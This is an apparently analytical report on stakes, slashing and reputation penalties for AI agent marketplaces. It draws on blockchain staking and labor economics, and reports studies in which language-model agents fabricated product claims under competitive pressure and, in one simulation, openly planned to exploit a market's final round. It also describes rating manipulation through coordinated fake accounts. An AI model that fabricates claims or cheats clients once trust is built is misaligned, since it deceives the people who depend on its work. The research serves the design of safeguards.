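Ethereum makes penalties larger when many validators offend at once. Alston and colleagues explain that one dishonest validator among hundreds of thousands can do almost nothing, whereas a large group might force through a fraudulent entry. Nothing on the network shows whether the validators in a group belong to several conspirators or to one owner. Each slashed validator loses a fraction of its stake equal to three times the share of all staked currency that belongs to validators slashed within about 18 days before or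 after. If that share is 1%, each loses 3% of its stake, and if it is a third, each loses everything.

Copying this rule would give operators a reason to avoid the most popular model, which could make the whole market less fragile. But it would also penalize operators most harshly when the most likely cause was a bug introduced by the model's developer, which the operators neither caused nor could have found. The rule makes sense for theft by a group of accounts acting together. For a fault that the agents share, it seems better to suspend the affected agents and compensate clients from a reserve, ideally with a contribution from the developer.

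### The record on Ethereum and Filecoin

Slashing in the strict sense is rare on Ethereum. In its first five years of staking, the network slashed a few hundred validators out of more than a million, mostly because operators had accidentally run the same validator on two machines. A slashed validator has to leave, and it pays further penalties while it waits. Alston and colleagues give the immediate penalty as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) on the standard stake of 32 ETH, but an upgrade in May 2025 had already cut it to about 0.008 ETH. Penalties still increase when validators commit offences at the same time.

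Most penalties on Ethereum are for failures in the votes by which validators confirm new entries, and they don't lead to expulsion. Operators still take the risk of slashing seriously. They have built safeguards against accidental double-signing, and at least one company that runs validators for other people advertises that none of its Ethereum validators has ever been penalized.

Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files, penalises a more routine kind of failure. Storage providers lock up collateral and must prove every day that they still hold the data. A provider that misses a proof pays a fee, which the network burns. If the failure is prolonged, the network ends the storage commitment and charges a higher penalty. These fees are a normal business expense, since a power cut or a broken disk can trigger one, and most are weak evidence of dishonesty.

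On Ethereum and Filecoin, a program can impose the penalty without anyone judging the quality of the work, because two conflicting signatures prove the offence on Ethereum and a missing proof is enough on Filecoin. Most agent markets lack this advantage. Alston and colleagues expect AI agents to need penalties as well, but note that when an agent has to use its judgement, it is often hard to tell afterwards whether it broke a rule or made a reasonable decision. The small number of slashes on Ethereum is therefore a poor guide to how often a market for security audits would slash, or how often its slashing decisions would be wrong.

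### What agent markets require now

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened its agent marketplace to developers on 30 June 2026, after a private trial with fifty companies (Ramesh, 2026, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*). Its main protection for clients is control over payment. Agents that post work "pay only when results are delivered," according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

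OKX's (2026) instructions for agents using its marketplace describe three roles. A user agent posts a task, a service provider does it, and evaluators settle disputes by submitting sealed votes and then revealing them. The overview of these roles mentions no stake for the service provider. A third-party directory, Claude Marketplaces' *Okx Ai*, lists "stake funds" among the marketplace's functions but doesn't specify who stakes or how much. The phrase may well refer to evaluators, since several of the designs described earlier require stakes from the people who judge disputes.

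OKX's *Features & Services* recommends escrow for parties that don't trust each other, for example when one agent hires another to produce marketing material. Escrow and dispute resolution were still under development when OKX launched its payments protocol, according to Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments*. Neither document describes an arrangement in which the hired agent risks its own money.

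Tokamak AI Layer builds on the ERC-8004 identity standard. Its documentation sets a minimum stake of 1,000 TON for "verified" operators and 10,000 TON for "premium" ones. TON here is the Tokamak Network's own token, so the dollar value of the stake changes with the token's price. The minimum depends on the operator's tier and not on the task, so a premium operator posts the same minimum whether its agent is fixing a typing error or auditing a contract that holds $10 million.

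Tokamak's agents run on a faster network connected to Ethereum, while their stakes are held on Ethereum itself. A randomly chosen validator re-runs an agent's task, and a bridge between the two networks carries any slashing decision back to the stake. The documentation describes a bounty for checking work, with 81% going to the validator, 9% to the agent and 10% to the treasury, but this split does not apply to slashed stakes. The listed contract addresses are on Thanos Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no real value, so the staking system is a working prototype and operators don't yet have real money at risk.

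## Losing reputation as a second penalty

A violation stays on an agent's card after the market has taken the stake. The policy engine reads the card whenever the agent bids for work, so the violation continues to cost the agent money. Suppose an agent does two large audits a month and makes $5,000 on each. After a proven violation:

- It wins three audits every two months instead of four, which costs it $2,500 a month.
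- Clients pay it $1,000 less per audit, which costs it $1,500 a month.
- A larger stake and slower payment under closer checks cost it another $1,000 a month.

If this lasts six months, the agent passes every later check, and it discounts future money by 1% a month, the mark on its card costs it about $29,000 in today's money. The market doesn't have to hold or collect any of that money.

### Adding the two penalties together

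An agent that fails a check loses the slashed part of its stake and some future income. Both losses depend on the same check, so the future income joins the slashed stake in the single-job condition. Qazi's condition for repeated work is

λS + δΦ ≥ Γ.

- *S* is the stake and λ (lambda) is the fraction of it that the market slashes.
- Φ (phi) is the value of lost standing. It measures how much more the agent can expect to earn, from the next period onward, if it passes the check than if it fails.
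- δ (delta) is the discount factor, which converts next period's money into today's. At 0.95, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents now.
- Γ is the penalty needed to deter the most tempting way to cheat.

The condition has to hold for every agent, including one already on probation, so Qazi uses the smallest Φ in the market.

The stake must therefore be at least (Γ − δΦ) / λ. In the running example, Γ is $50,000. The auditor above would lose $29,000 in future income, so it needs to post only $21,000 if the market slashes the whole stake. If the market slashes half, the auditor needs to post $42,000 instead of $100,000, so each dollar of future income replaces two dollars of stake. This is the formal reason for asking established agents for less stake than newcomers, but only income that a failed check would take away counts. An agent whose loyal clients never look at its card may earn a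 lot but lose little of that income after a failed check.

*AME* derives a similar rule for sellers of computing power, but leaves out false alarms. In its standard case, doing the work costs 60% of the fee, cheating saves four fifths of that cost, and the market audits one job in ten. Without reputation, the stake must exceed 3.8 times the fee. If a seller caught cheating would also lose future income, the required stake falls by the amount of that loss. According to *AME*, a small stake is enough once the future loss reaches just 48% of a fee, but this ignores the nine in ten cheats that escape an audit. By the paper's own formula, the future loss must reach 3.8 times the fee.

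*AME* also reports a simulation with 100 simple learning programs, not language models. With a stake and a 10% audit rate, the programs ended up honest 89.1% of the time. Adding reputation raised this to 95.7%, about as much as raising the audit rate to 14% would have.

### What good standing has to pay

Qazi works through a case in which Γ is 20 units, the largest stake allowed is 10, the market slashes all of it and the discount factor is 0.95. Lost standing must supply the other 10 units. Probation ends with the first passed check, so failing costs the agent exactly one period at the lower rate of pay. If *D* is the pay difference,

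10 + 0.95 × D = 20, so D ≈ 10.53.

Probation pay can't be too low either, or agents would quit. Honest service costs 10 units, false slashes cost an average of 0.5, locking up the stake costs 1, and the agent could earn 2 elsewhere. Probation therefore has to pay at least the sum of these, 13.5, and good standing has to pay about 24.

That makes reputation an expensive deterrent in this example. Checks wrongly fail an honest agent 5% of the time, so it spends 5% of its time on probation and receives 23.5 units per period on average. If the market could ask for a stake of 20 instead, it would need no pay difference and could pay everyone 15, saving the clients or the network 8.5 units per agent per period. Reputation is cheap only when good agents already earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because clients prefer a proven auditor and will pay more for one.

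Labor economists know this arrangement well. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, model workers whose employers can only sometimes tell whether they are shirking. Firing a worker is no punishment if an equally good job is available the next day, so employers pay more than they would need to just to attract staff. In the model, the extra pay is

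cost of effort × (a + b + r) / q,

where *a* is the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs, *b* is the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, *r* is the interest rate and *q* is the rate at which employers catch shirkers. Suppose effort costs a worker $1,000 a month, *q* is 20% a month, and *b* and *r* add up to 6%. If a fired worker needs ten months on average to find another job, the extra pay is $800 a month. If it takes two months, the extra pay is $2,800. An agent that can move to another marketplace within a day, where nobody reads its old card, would have to earn an enormous premium before losing its place became a serious threat.

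Shapiro and Stiglitz considered having workers post bonds, which would serve the same purpose as a stake. They objected that workers may not have the money and that an employer would be tempted to accuse them falsely and keep the bond. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* describes the bond argument as the most important theoretical criticism of models in which extra pay discourages shirking, since a bond could make the extra pay unnecessary, but notes that explicit up-front bonds are rare. Agent markets can address the risk of false accusations by having someone other than the client hold the stake and decide the case. Small operators, like workers, may still lack the money to post one.

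### One steep step or a long ladder

A market could make an agent pass several checks, one per step, before it returns to good standing. Qazi finds that a long probation at the same low pay is counterproductive, because an agent that has just entered probation has less to lose by failing a check. If it fails, it stays on the first step, and if it passes, it moves up a step but earns no more. The reward for passing comes only after the last step, and the agent may fail again before then.

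The following figures come from applying Qazi's formulas to the example above, with the pay difference fixed at 10.53:

| Checks to pass at probation pay | Loss from failing, newly demoted agent | Loss from failing, agent in good standing | Honest agent's time on probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 43.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 69.3 | 40% |

With five steps, a newly demoted agent faces a total penalty of about 16.6 units after discounting, less than the 20 required. For a given difference between the lowest and highest pay, the best schedule raises pay all at once, right after the first step. Later steps then pay the same as good standing and serve no purpose, so Qazi concludes that a single probation tier is enough. Longer ladders make sense only for reasons outside the model, such as a limit on what agents in some tiers may earn.

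This result depends on asking every agent for the same stake. The third column shows that a long ladder is a much stronger threat to agents in good standing, which are the most likely to get valuable jobs. A market that can vary the stake could use a long ladder and ask for more collateral on the first step. With five steps, agents in good standing would need no stake, while newly demoted agents would need about 13.4 units. That is above the example's limit of 10, so the market would have to restrict newly demoted agents to jobs where they could gain less by cheating. The long ladder would also keep honest agents on probation for nearly a quarter of their time.

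### What the condition leaves out

Qazi, who works at the investment firm Volt Capital, derives these results mathematically and doesn't test them on data from a working network. Qazi assumes that each provider has only one identity, because an agent that can return under a new account escapes its record. Qazi also assumes that auditors report truthfully and that a slashed provider refills its stake immediately. In practice, an operator that needs a month to find the money loses a month of income, which makes the penalty harsher for poorer operators.

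The model also assumes that an agent's reputation does not affect how much it can gain by cheating, and this assumption matters more for agent markets. Gatta and colleagues argue that reputation attracts more business and so increases what an agent can take. Suppose the auditor's good record wins it the $10 million contract. Deterring it from stealing 1% of the money takes a penalty of $250,000, and the $29,000 of future income it would lose covers little of that. An established agent should therefore get a discount on jobs like those it already does, but not automatically on much larger ones.

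Future income also stops being a deterrent when an agent plans to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both buyers and sellers. When reputation was the only safeguard, every seller said before acting that it intended to exploit the end of the game. In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with $8, which a buyer could win by showing that the claim was false. The number of high-quality products then held up through the last round. A stake still deters cheating on an agent's last job if the market holds it until the checks are over.

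### A penalty based on complaints

In the models so far, somebody checks the work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a market where complaints are the only evidence about the work. The sellers were agents running on four older language models, and they wrote product listings based on real brand catalogs. Each agent knew some of its product's true features and could add others. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of these added features that the product's full record didn't support.

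Even with the standard honesty instruction, the agents' fabrication rate was 63–80% under pressure to beat competitors. A warning that false claims would damage their reputation reduced fabrication in two of the models, but rates under the strongest pressure still ranged from 43% to 81%.

A seller's reputation *r* runs from 0 to 1 and recovers a little each round. The proposed rule, called CARP, subtracts a penalty of

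c × (1 + k × r) × (complaint rate − tolerance),

or nothing if the complaint rate is within the tolerance. Here *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance protects honest sellers, since satisfied buyers also complain by mistake. At the standard settings they do so about 5% of the time, and the tolerance is about 7.5%. The factor *k* makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, on the theory that buyers scrutinize them less and complain less often when misled. With *k* at 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much reputation as a seller with a rating of zero. Yang and colleagues assume this drop in complaints and do not measure it.

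Lower reputation means fewer sales, so false complaints cost honest sellers money under most rules:

| Rule | Sales an honest seller keeps |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Fixed penalty per complaint | 91% |
| Moving average of recent complaints | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Alarm when excess complaints build up | 96% |
| CARP without the tolerance | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

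CARP also had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. Part of this benefit doesn't require sellers to change their behavior, because a dishonest seller with a low rating reaches fewer buyers.

The penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote, and they kept making false claims even as they lost sales. Fabrication fell only when the system added a note after a drop in reputation, telling the agent that its last change was hurting it and should be reversed. When the note stayed in place for all later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Explaining the link between false claims and lost sales in every round worked less well, and fabrication stayed near 50%.

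Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest rather than obedience. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because no group received the same note without a penalty. Some agents may have followed an instruction to undo their last change. In a real market, the penalty would probably work through operators, who would see their income fall and have a reason to change their agents' instructions, even if the agents never connected the loss to their own behavior.

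### When complaints stop working

A seller that knows the tolerance can mislead some buyers and still stay within it. Suppose misled buyers complain 55% of the time and satisfied ones 5%. A seller that misleads one buyer in twenty then has a complaint rate of 0.05 × 55% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.5%, and incurs no penalty. When the researchers told the agents to stay just under the tolerance, the agents exceeded it, with fabrication rates of 47–77%, and their reputations collapsed. More capable models may well manage to stay within it.

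The rule fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, because the detection gap is then too small to use. If misled buyers complain only 7.5% of the time, a seller can mislead every buyer without exceeding the tolerance. Complaints are therefore a poor check on security audits, though they may work for translations or product descriptions.

Small numbers of jobs cause a different problem. An honest seller with 1,000 sales will almost never exceed a 7.5% complaint rate if its true rate is 5%. An honest auditor with the same true rate but only 20 jobs exceeds it if two or more clients complain by mistake, which happens about 26% of the time. A market for large jobs would need to allow a higher complaint rate for agents with few jobs, or review each complaint.

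### How fast a penalized agent should recover

The faster an agent recovers, the less stake its reputation can replace. If the auditor in the first example recovered in three months instead of six, it would lose only about $14,700 and need a stake of $35,300. If recovery took a year, it would lose about $56,300 and in theory need no stake.

Slow recovery is hard on honest agents when the market penalizes every failed check. The auditor does nine audits during a six-month probation. If honest work fails 10% of the time and any failure restarts the probation, an honest auditor has only a 39% chance of completing it without a restart. Long penalties make sense for violations the market has firmly established, such as a theft recorded in the agent's own logs. A short, steep pay cut is fairer for an ordinary failed check.

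Letting reputation recover quickly encourages repeat offenses. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, when the note appeared only in the round after a drop in reputation, agents began fabricating again once their reputation had recovered. But a permanent mark doesn't suit every violation. An agent that can never regain its reputation has none left to lose, so only its stake can deter it from further violations. Banning such an agent would be better than keeping it in the market with a permanent mark.

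The kind of work that counts toward recovery also matters. In the network that Huang and colleagues propose, an auditor whose reputation has fallen to 0.5 gets back to 0.9 after 16 correct votes in a row, however easy they were. If a market applied this rule to agents, an agent could make up for a serious violation by completing a batch of trivial jobs. Chishti and colleagues require rigorous verification while an agent rebuilds trust, which helps, but the market should also limit the size of the jobs the agent can regain access to, because doing small jobs well is little evidence of honesty.

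Clients that are AI agents may impose their own penalty for a mistake by checking later work more often. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had six language models play a game in which checking a teammate's answer cost a coin and relying on a wrong one could be fatal. When a scripted teammate was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks from 4.9 per game to 1.3. When that teammate was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten, Opus averaged 2.1 checks per game over those ten. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread the extra checks over the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistakes.

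The timing of errors also mattered. After two wrong answers in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate. When the same two errors were four games apart, the share was 24%, about the same as after a single error. Chen used simple arithmetic puzzles, with only ten runs for each pattern of errors and five for the teammate that was always right, so the exact figures may not carry over to paid work. But if AI clients judge agents this way, a cheat that spaces out its violations will be penalized less, unless the clients also consult a card that counts them.

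## Agents that drop a bad record and start again

A card that counts violations penalizes an agent only while the agent keeps its account. The auditor in the previous section would lose $29,000 in future income after a proven violation. Suppose its operator could open a new account for $2,000 and would lose $10,000 in income before clients hired the new agent as often as the old one. The operator would then abandon the old account, and the reputation penalty would be only $12,000, however harsh the mark on the card. Deterring the $20,000 theft takes a total penalty of $50,000, so the stake would have to rise from $21,000 to $38,000.

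### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when online auctions and chat rooms were new. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 unit each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can see what each account has done before. In every round some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

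If players can't change accounts, a simple rule keeps them honest: cheat only those who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails when new accounts are free, because a player can take the 2 units and return in the next round as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single mistake or troublemaker would end all cooperation.

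In one arrangement that survives mistakes, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds, and average earnings are about 5% lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better.

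An established account must be worth enough more than a new one that nobody gains by cheating and coming back. In this model, the least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer income from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on small jobs wastes more, because nobody receives the income they forgo. That counts against trial jobs as a deterrent, but the model assumes all agents are equally skilled, so it leaves out what trial jobs reveal about an agent's competence.

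An agent market could impose dues on newcomers in the form of lower fees, slower payment or a larger stake. Honest newcomers would owe these dues too, because the market can't tell them apart from cheats returning under new identities.

### Entry fees and waiting periods

A market can also collect the dues openly by charging for each account. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee itself wastes nothing, since it only moves money. But when players differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter the rich can exclude the poor. In one of their examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a unit of money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A poor player can earn at most about 10 units in a lifetime, but the fee has to exceed 100 units before paying it again would outweigh the 1 unit a rich player gains by cheating.

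An operator that loses a refundable stake for cheating can post another under a new account and get that one back if the agent behaves. Losing the stake therefore punishes the cheating, but only a fee for opening an account punishes the operator for starting again. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to forfeitable bonds because a fee needs no authority to decide who misbehaved. They also propose that an issuer check each person's identity and grant one pseudonym per market, without learning what the pseudonym is. For agents, the pseudonym would have to go to the operator, because an operator can copy an agent at will.

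According to Qazi, to prevent resets, the cost of a new account, the slashed stake and the earnings lost while money is locked up must add up to at least the benefit of escaping probation. In the earlier example with a pay difference of 10.53 units, that benefit is about 10. If the operator could earn 2 units a period elsewhere, a lock-up of six periods costs it about 10. If it could earn only 0.5, even an endless lock-up costs it at most 9.5, which is less than the benefit.

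Counting the slashed stake here seems to overstate the deterrent to starting again. An operator that has lost its whole stake must post a new one whether it keeps its account or opens another. Starting every new account on probation, which is another form of dues, is a more reliable remedy. Hardware keys can enforce Qazi's assumption of one identity per provider in a storage or wireless network, but a software agent isn't tied to a device.

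### A model of cashing in a reputation

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can build up a reputation, cheat once to exploit it, and start again. The main quantities, with their baseline values, are:

- *F*, the level of the agent's reputation, and *M*, its depth, both between 0 and 1.
- *v*, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent each period. It equals √(*F* × *M*), so an agent with a perfect score but a depth of 0.25 handles half of the maximum.
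- θ (theta), the share of that volume the agent can steal: 0.7.
- *f*, the fee it earns on the volume if it is honest: 0.06.
- *s*, the stake as a share of the volume.
- *a*, the cost of locking up each unit of stake for one period. The paper tries several values, including 0.05.
- *R*, the fixed cost of starting again: 0.05.

An honest agent earns *fv*, pays *asv* for its locked capital, and spends something on doing the work well. Good work earns good ratings, which gradually raise *F*, while continued activity raises *M*. An agent that cheats takes θ*v*, loses its stake *sv* and pays *R*. It then restarts with *F* and *M* at 0.01 and gets 1% of the maximum business.

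Leaving aside the cost of good work and everything after the current period, cheating and honesty pay equally when

*s* = (θ − *f* − *R*/*v*) / (1 − *a*).

At full volume this is (0.7 − 0.06 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 62%. If full volume is $100,000, the stake is about $62,100. A cheating agent takes $70,000, loses the stake and pays $5,000 to restart, which leaves about $2,900. An honest agent earns $6,000 and pays $3,100 for its capital, which leaves the same amount.

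The required share is lower for smaller agents because the restart cost is fixed. At a quarter of full volume, the required share is 46%. If restarting cost nothing, it would be 67% at every volume.

### What the threshold leaves out

The formula assumes that the market always slashes cheats and never slashes honest agents. Suppose instead that cheats lose their stake 50% of the time and honest agents 10% of the time, as in the running example, and nothing else changes. The denominator falls from 0.95 to 0.35, and the required stake rises from 62% to 169% of the volume.

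The cost of doing the work properly also raises the threshold, since an agent that cheats avoids that cost. If this cost were 2% of full volume, the threshold would be 64%.

Future income has the opposite effect, as in the previous section, so a stake well below 62% may be enough. Gatta and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a single-period benchmark and solve separately for the agent's best long-term plan.

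### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose, but it also attracts more money that the agent could steal. Which effect is stronger depends on the fee, the share of the money the agent can steal, and how much it values future income.

Gatta and colleagues get an exact answer for reputations that change very slowly. An honest agent can then count on roughly the same volume in every later period. With no stake and a discount factor of δ, its fees are worth *fv* / (1 − δ) today, whereas theft brings in θ*v* once. Both amounts are proportional to the volume, so temptation increases with reputation when

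θ > *f* / (1 − δ).

At the baseline values and a discount factor of 0.9, the right side is 0.6, less than the stealable share of 0.7. The table applies their formula with no stake and a full volume of $100,000:

| Volume entrusted to the agent | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $9,500 |
| $45,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,500 |

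The agent behaves well until it handles more than about $45,000, then cheats. Until then, clients who check its record see only honest work. Building up an account costs the operator little because the agent earns ordinary fees along the way. One operator can also build up several accounts at once.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the fees on $100,000 would be worth $120,000 and the agent would stay honest. Below about 0.914, it would cheat. In the model, the discount factor is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, so an agent that translates documents all day has more reason to protect its reputation than one hired for a large audit every few months.

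The slow-change assumption makes restarting look worse than it is, because it keeps a new account at 1% of full volume indefinitely. It also lets an honest agent keep its reputation without effort. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, temptation rose with reputation at every level when changes were very slow, but not at every level when they were faster.

### Lowering a score or forcing a full restart

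After a violation, a market can lower the existing account's score or make the agent start again with no record. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a depth of 0.8, for example, handles about $85,000 a period. If each period's evidence counts for a tenth of the updated record, a rating of zero for a theft lowers the level to 0.81. The depth rises slightly because the theft is one more recorded interaction. The agent still handles about $81,000 a period, compared with $1,000 after a full restart.

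Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the value of future business is held fixed, letting an agent keep more of its reputation after cheating never makes cheating less attractive. In their numerical results, where that value could change, a full restart generally left fewer situations in which cheating was worthwhile.

If the penalty on an account is much harsher than starting again, the operator will abandon the account. The harshest useful penalty is therefore to treat a proven thief as a newcomer, whatever its earlier record. To deter theft more strongly, the market has to treat all new accounts more harshly, take a larger stake or identify the operator.

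### Discounts for trusted agents

A policy engine that lowers stakes as an agent's reputation grows can require the smallest stake when the agent can steal the most. Suppose it requires 60% of the volume when the agent handles $10,000 and 5% when it handles $100,000. The stake falls from $6,000 to $5,000, while the amount the agent can steal rises from $7,000 to $70,000.

With the baseline values and a discount factor of 0.9, the small agent would lose $4,000 by stealing, before counting its future fees. The large agent would gain $60,000, slightly more than the $57,500 that honest work is worth to it. A stake of about 11% would be enough to keep the large agent honest if slashing were certain. That is far below the single-period threshold of 62%, so some discount on the stake is justified, but a 5% stake is too low.

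The engine should therefore set the discount in dollars and allow for the possibility that the agent could open a new account. A percentage discount based only on the score doesn't account for growth in what the agent handles. In the same model, however, larger stakes raise the cost of honest work and can reduce the effort agents put into it.

### How cheaply an operator can buy a reputation

Restarting is less of a penalty if the operator can quickly give the new account a good record. Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries suggest that this is easy. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needed only one new top rating to raise its average score above 90 out of 100, which cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.3 cents on Base. *AgentValve* cites their study as evidence of the problem.

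The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. The registry also averages ratings without limiting them to a fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. A fixed scale with a maximum of 100 would prevent that, but owners could still inflate their agents' averages. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 with 20 more ratings of 100, which would cost about 5 cents on Base.

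To look for actual manipulation, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source.

| Network | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no ratings left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
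| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Some of these reviewers may be independent, since a shared source of money doesn't prove shared control. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks automated. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that x402 commonly uses. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that Base held 79% of the feedback on 26 networks, but only 10.5% of the registered identities.

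Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Little money was at risk so far, as the median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it. The researchers did not test whether manipulation had caused clients any losses.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians or trimmed averages, capping the influence of each group of reviewers and tying ratings to real payments. Payment records alone wouldn't stop an operator from hiring its own agent, since the operator would get back all the money except the transaction costs.

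### Limiting what clients entrust to a group of accounts

*AgentValve* instead limits losses from fake accounts without identifying them. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A client can pay an unfamiliar agent only if a chain of participants connects them and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The system reserves that amount of trust until the client rates the work. A good rating releases it and adds a direct link from the client to the agent, while a bad one permanently uses it up.

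If honest participants have extended $20 of trust in total to a group of accounts that one cheat controls, the group can put at most $20 of honest clients' payments at risk at any one time. The cheat can add thousands of accounts that all vouch for one another, but every payment from outside the group still has to pass through the same $20 of trust. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the limit didn't change. Under rules that added up positive ratings or reported sales, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts.

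A new provider pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of starting trust from an account that the system trusts from the outset. An operator that pays $50 for a new account can therefore take at most $50 by abusing that starting trust, so repeated resets aren't profitable. The operator can earn more trust through honest sales and exploit it later, but only up to the amount clients have extended.

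The limit applies at a single moment and doesn't cap losses over time. If a client doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for rating the work, the system releases the reserved trust and the agent can use it again. The limit also covers only payments. A client that pays $5,000 for an audit of the $10 million contract uses $5,000 of trust, no matter how much the auditor could steal from the contract.

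Honest agents also lose business when the network of trust is thin. The researchers built a test network from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments. The links could not have carried 44 of them by any route. The system approved 50 of the 100 under generous limits on the length and number of routes, and 13 under the tightest limits. In a simulated network with 8,192 participants and six links each, it approved nearly all payments under the generous limits.

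## What stakes cost honest agents

A stake costs an operator money even if its agent never cheats. The operator can't use the money while the market holds it, and loses some or all of the stake whenever a check wrongly fails honest work.

Suppose the market in the running example improves its check, so that 5% of honest agents and 45% of cheating ones fail it. The detection gap is still 0.4, so deterring a $20,000 theft still takes a $50,000 stake. An honest operator then loses an average of $2,500 per job to false slashes. If the market holds the stake for 30 days and the operator could have earned 10% a year on the money, each job costs the operator another $411.

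Qazi combines these costs in a participation condition. An honest agent takes part only if

pay ≥ cost of the work + earnings available elsewhere + stake × (slashed fraction × false-slash rate + cost of capital).

An agent that spends $1,500 to carry out an audit, and could earn $500 elsewhere in the same time, needs a fee of at least $2,000 if there is no stake. The $50,000 stake raises that minimum to $4,911.

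### Which jobs become too expensive

The stake depends on what the agent could gain by cheating, so the cost of posting it can be trivial on one job and many times the fee on another. The table uses the same detection gap, false-slash rate and cost of capital as above.

| Job | Gain from cheating | Stake | Average false slashes | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 job where the agent can only skimp | $1,500 | $3,750 | $188 | $31 (30 days) |
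| $200 job with access to a customer list | $20,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 | $411 (30 days) |
| Audit of the $10 million contract | $100,000 | $250,000 | $12,500 | $6,164 (90 days) |

The stake hardly affects the price of the first job. It would raise the price of the second from $200 to about $3,100, so the client would do better to keep the list away from the agent. A service that handles $10 million can probably afford an extra $18,700 for an audit, but an auditor charging $5,000 would lose money.

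If the market slashes the whole stake, false slashes cost an honest agent 12.5 cents for every dollar it could steal. This is the false-slash rate divided by the detection gap. Checking fewer jobs doesn't reduce this cost because the stake has to rise in proportion, which also raises the capital cost.

Clients recover part of the higher price if they receive the slashed stakes, which average $2,500 per honest job in the running example. They recover nothing if the market burns the stakes.

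### The daily cost of a stake in AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang estimate that locking up a $376,259 stake for a day for high-risk work in AgentCity costs about $52 at 5% a year and $103 at 10%. With the threefold safety margin they recommend, it would cost about $155 and $309. Running the language model costs only $0.10–1.00 per task. Ruan and Zhang conclude that only operators with cheap or idle capital could sensibly take high-risk work, and that established, well-funded operators might end up doing most of it.

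Their figures suggest that forgone interest is not the main obstacle. They calculate that, at a 10% cost of capital, an agent with average reputation could afford to bid as little as $36.47 for an eight-hour task on a $100,000 mission with a 2% protocol fee. If the mission's budget were split evenly among eight tasks, as in another of their examples, each task would have $12,500 to spend. A small operator would have more trouble raising the $376,259 stake.

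The calculation assumes that the market returns the stake as soon as the task ends. If the market held the stake for 90 days to give hidden faults time to appear, the capital cost would be about $9,300.

It also leaves out false slashes. AgentCity takes 33% of a stake per slash, so if checkers wrongly failed 1% of honest work, honest agents would lose an average of $1,242 per task. Their lowest affordable bid would rise from $36 to about $1,320.

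### Pooling stakes

To lower the cost of staking, Ruan and Zhang propose letting agents pool their money. Ten agents could each put in $37,626, and the pool would then post the full stake for a task that one of them performs. At a 10% annual cost of capital, each member's cost would fall to about $10 a day. Members keep separate reputations and can't withdraw their money while the pool is backing a task.

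When the market slashes the stake, each member loses in proportion to its contribution. A 33% slash takes about $124,000, or $12,400 from each of the ten members. Ruan and Zhang write that the slashed agent bears most of the loss, but under their proportional rule that happens only if that agent contributed most of the stake.

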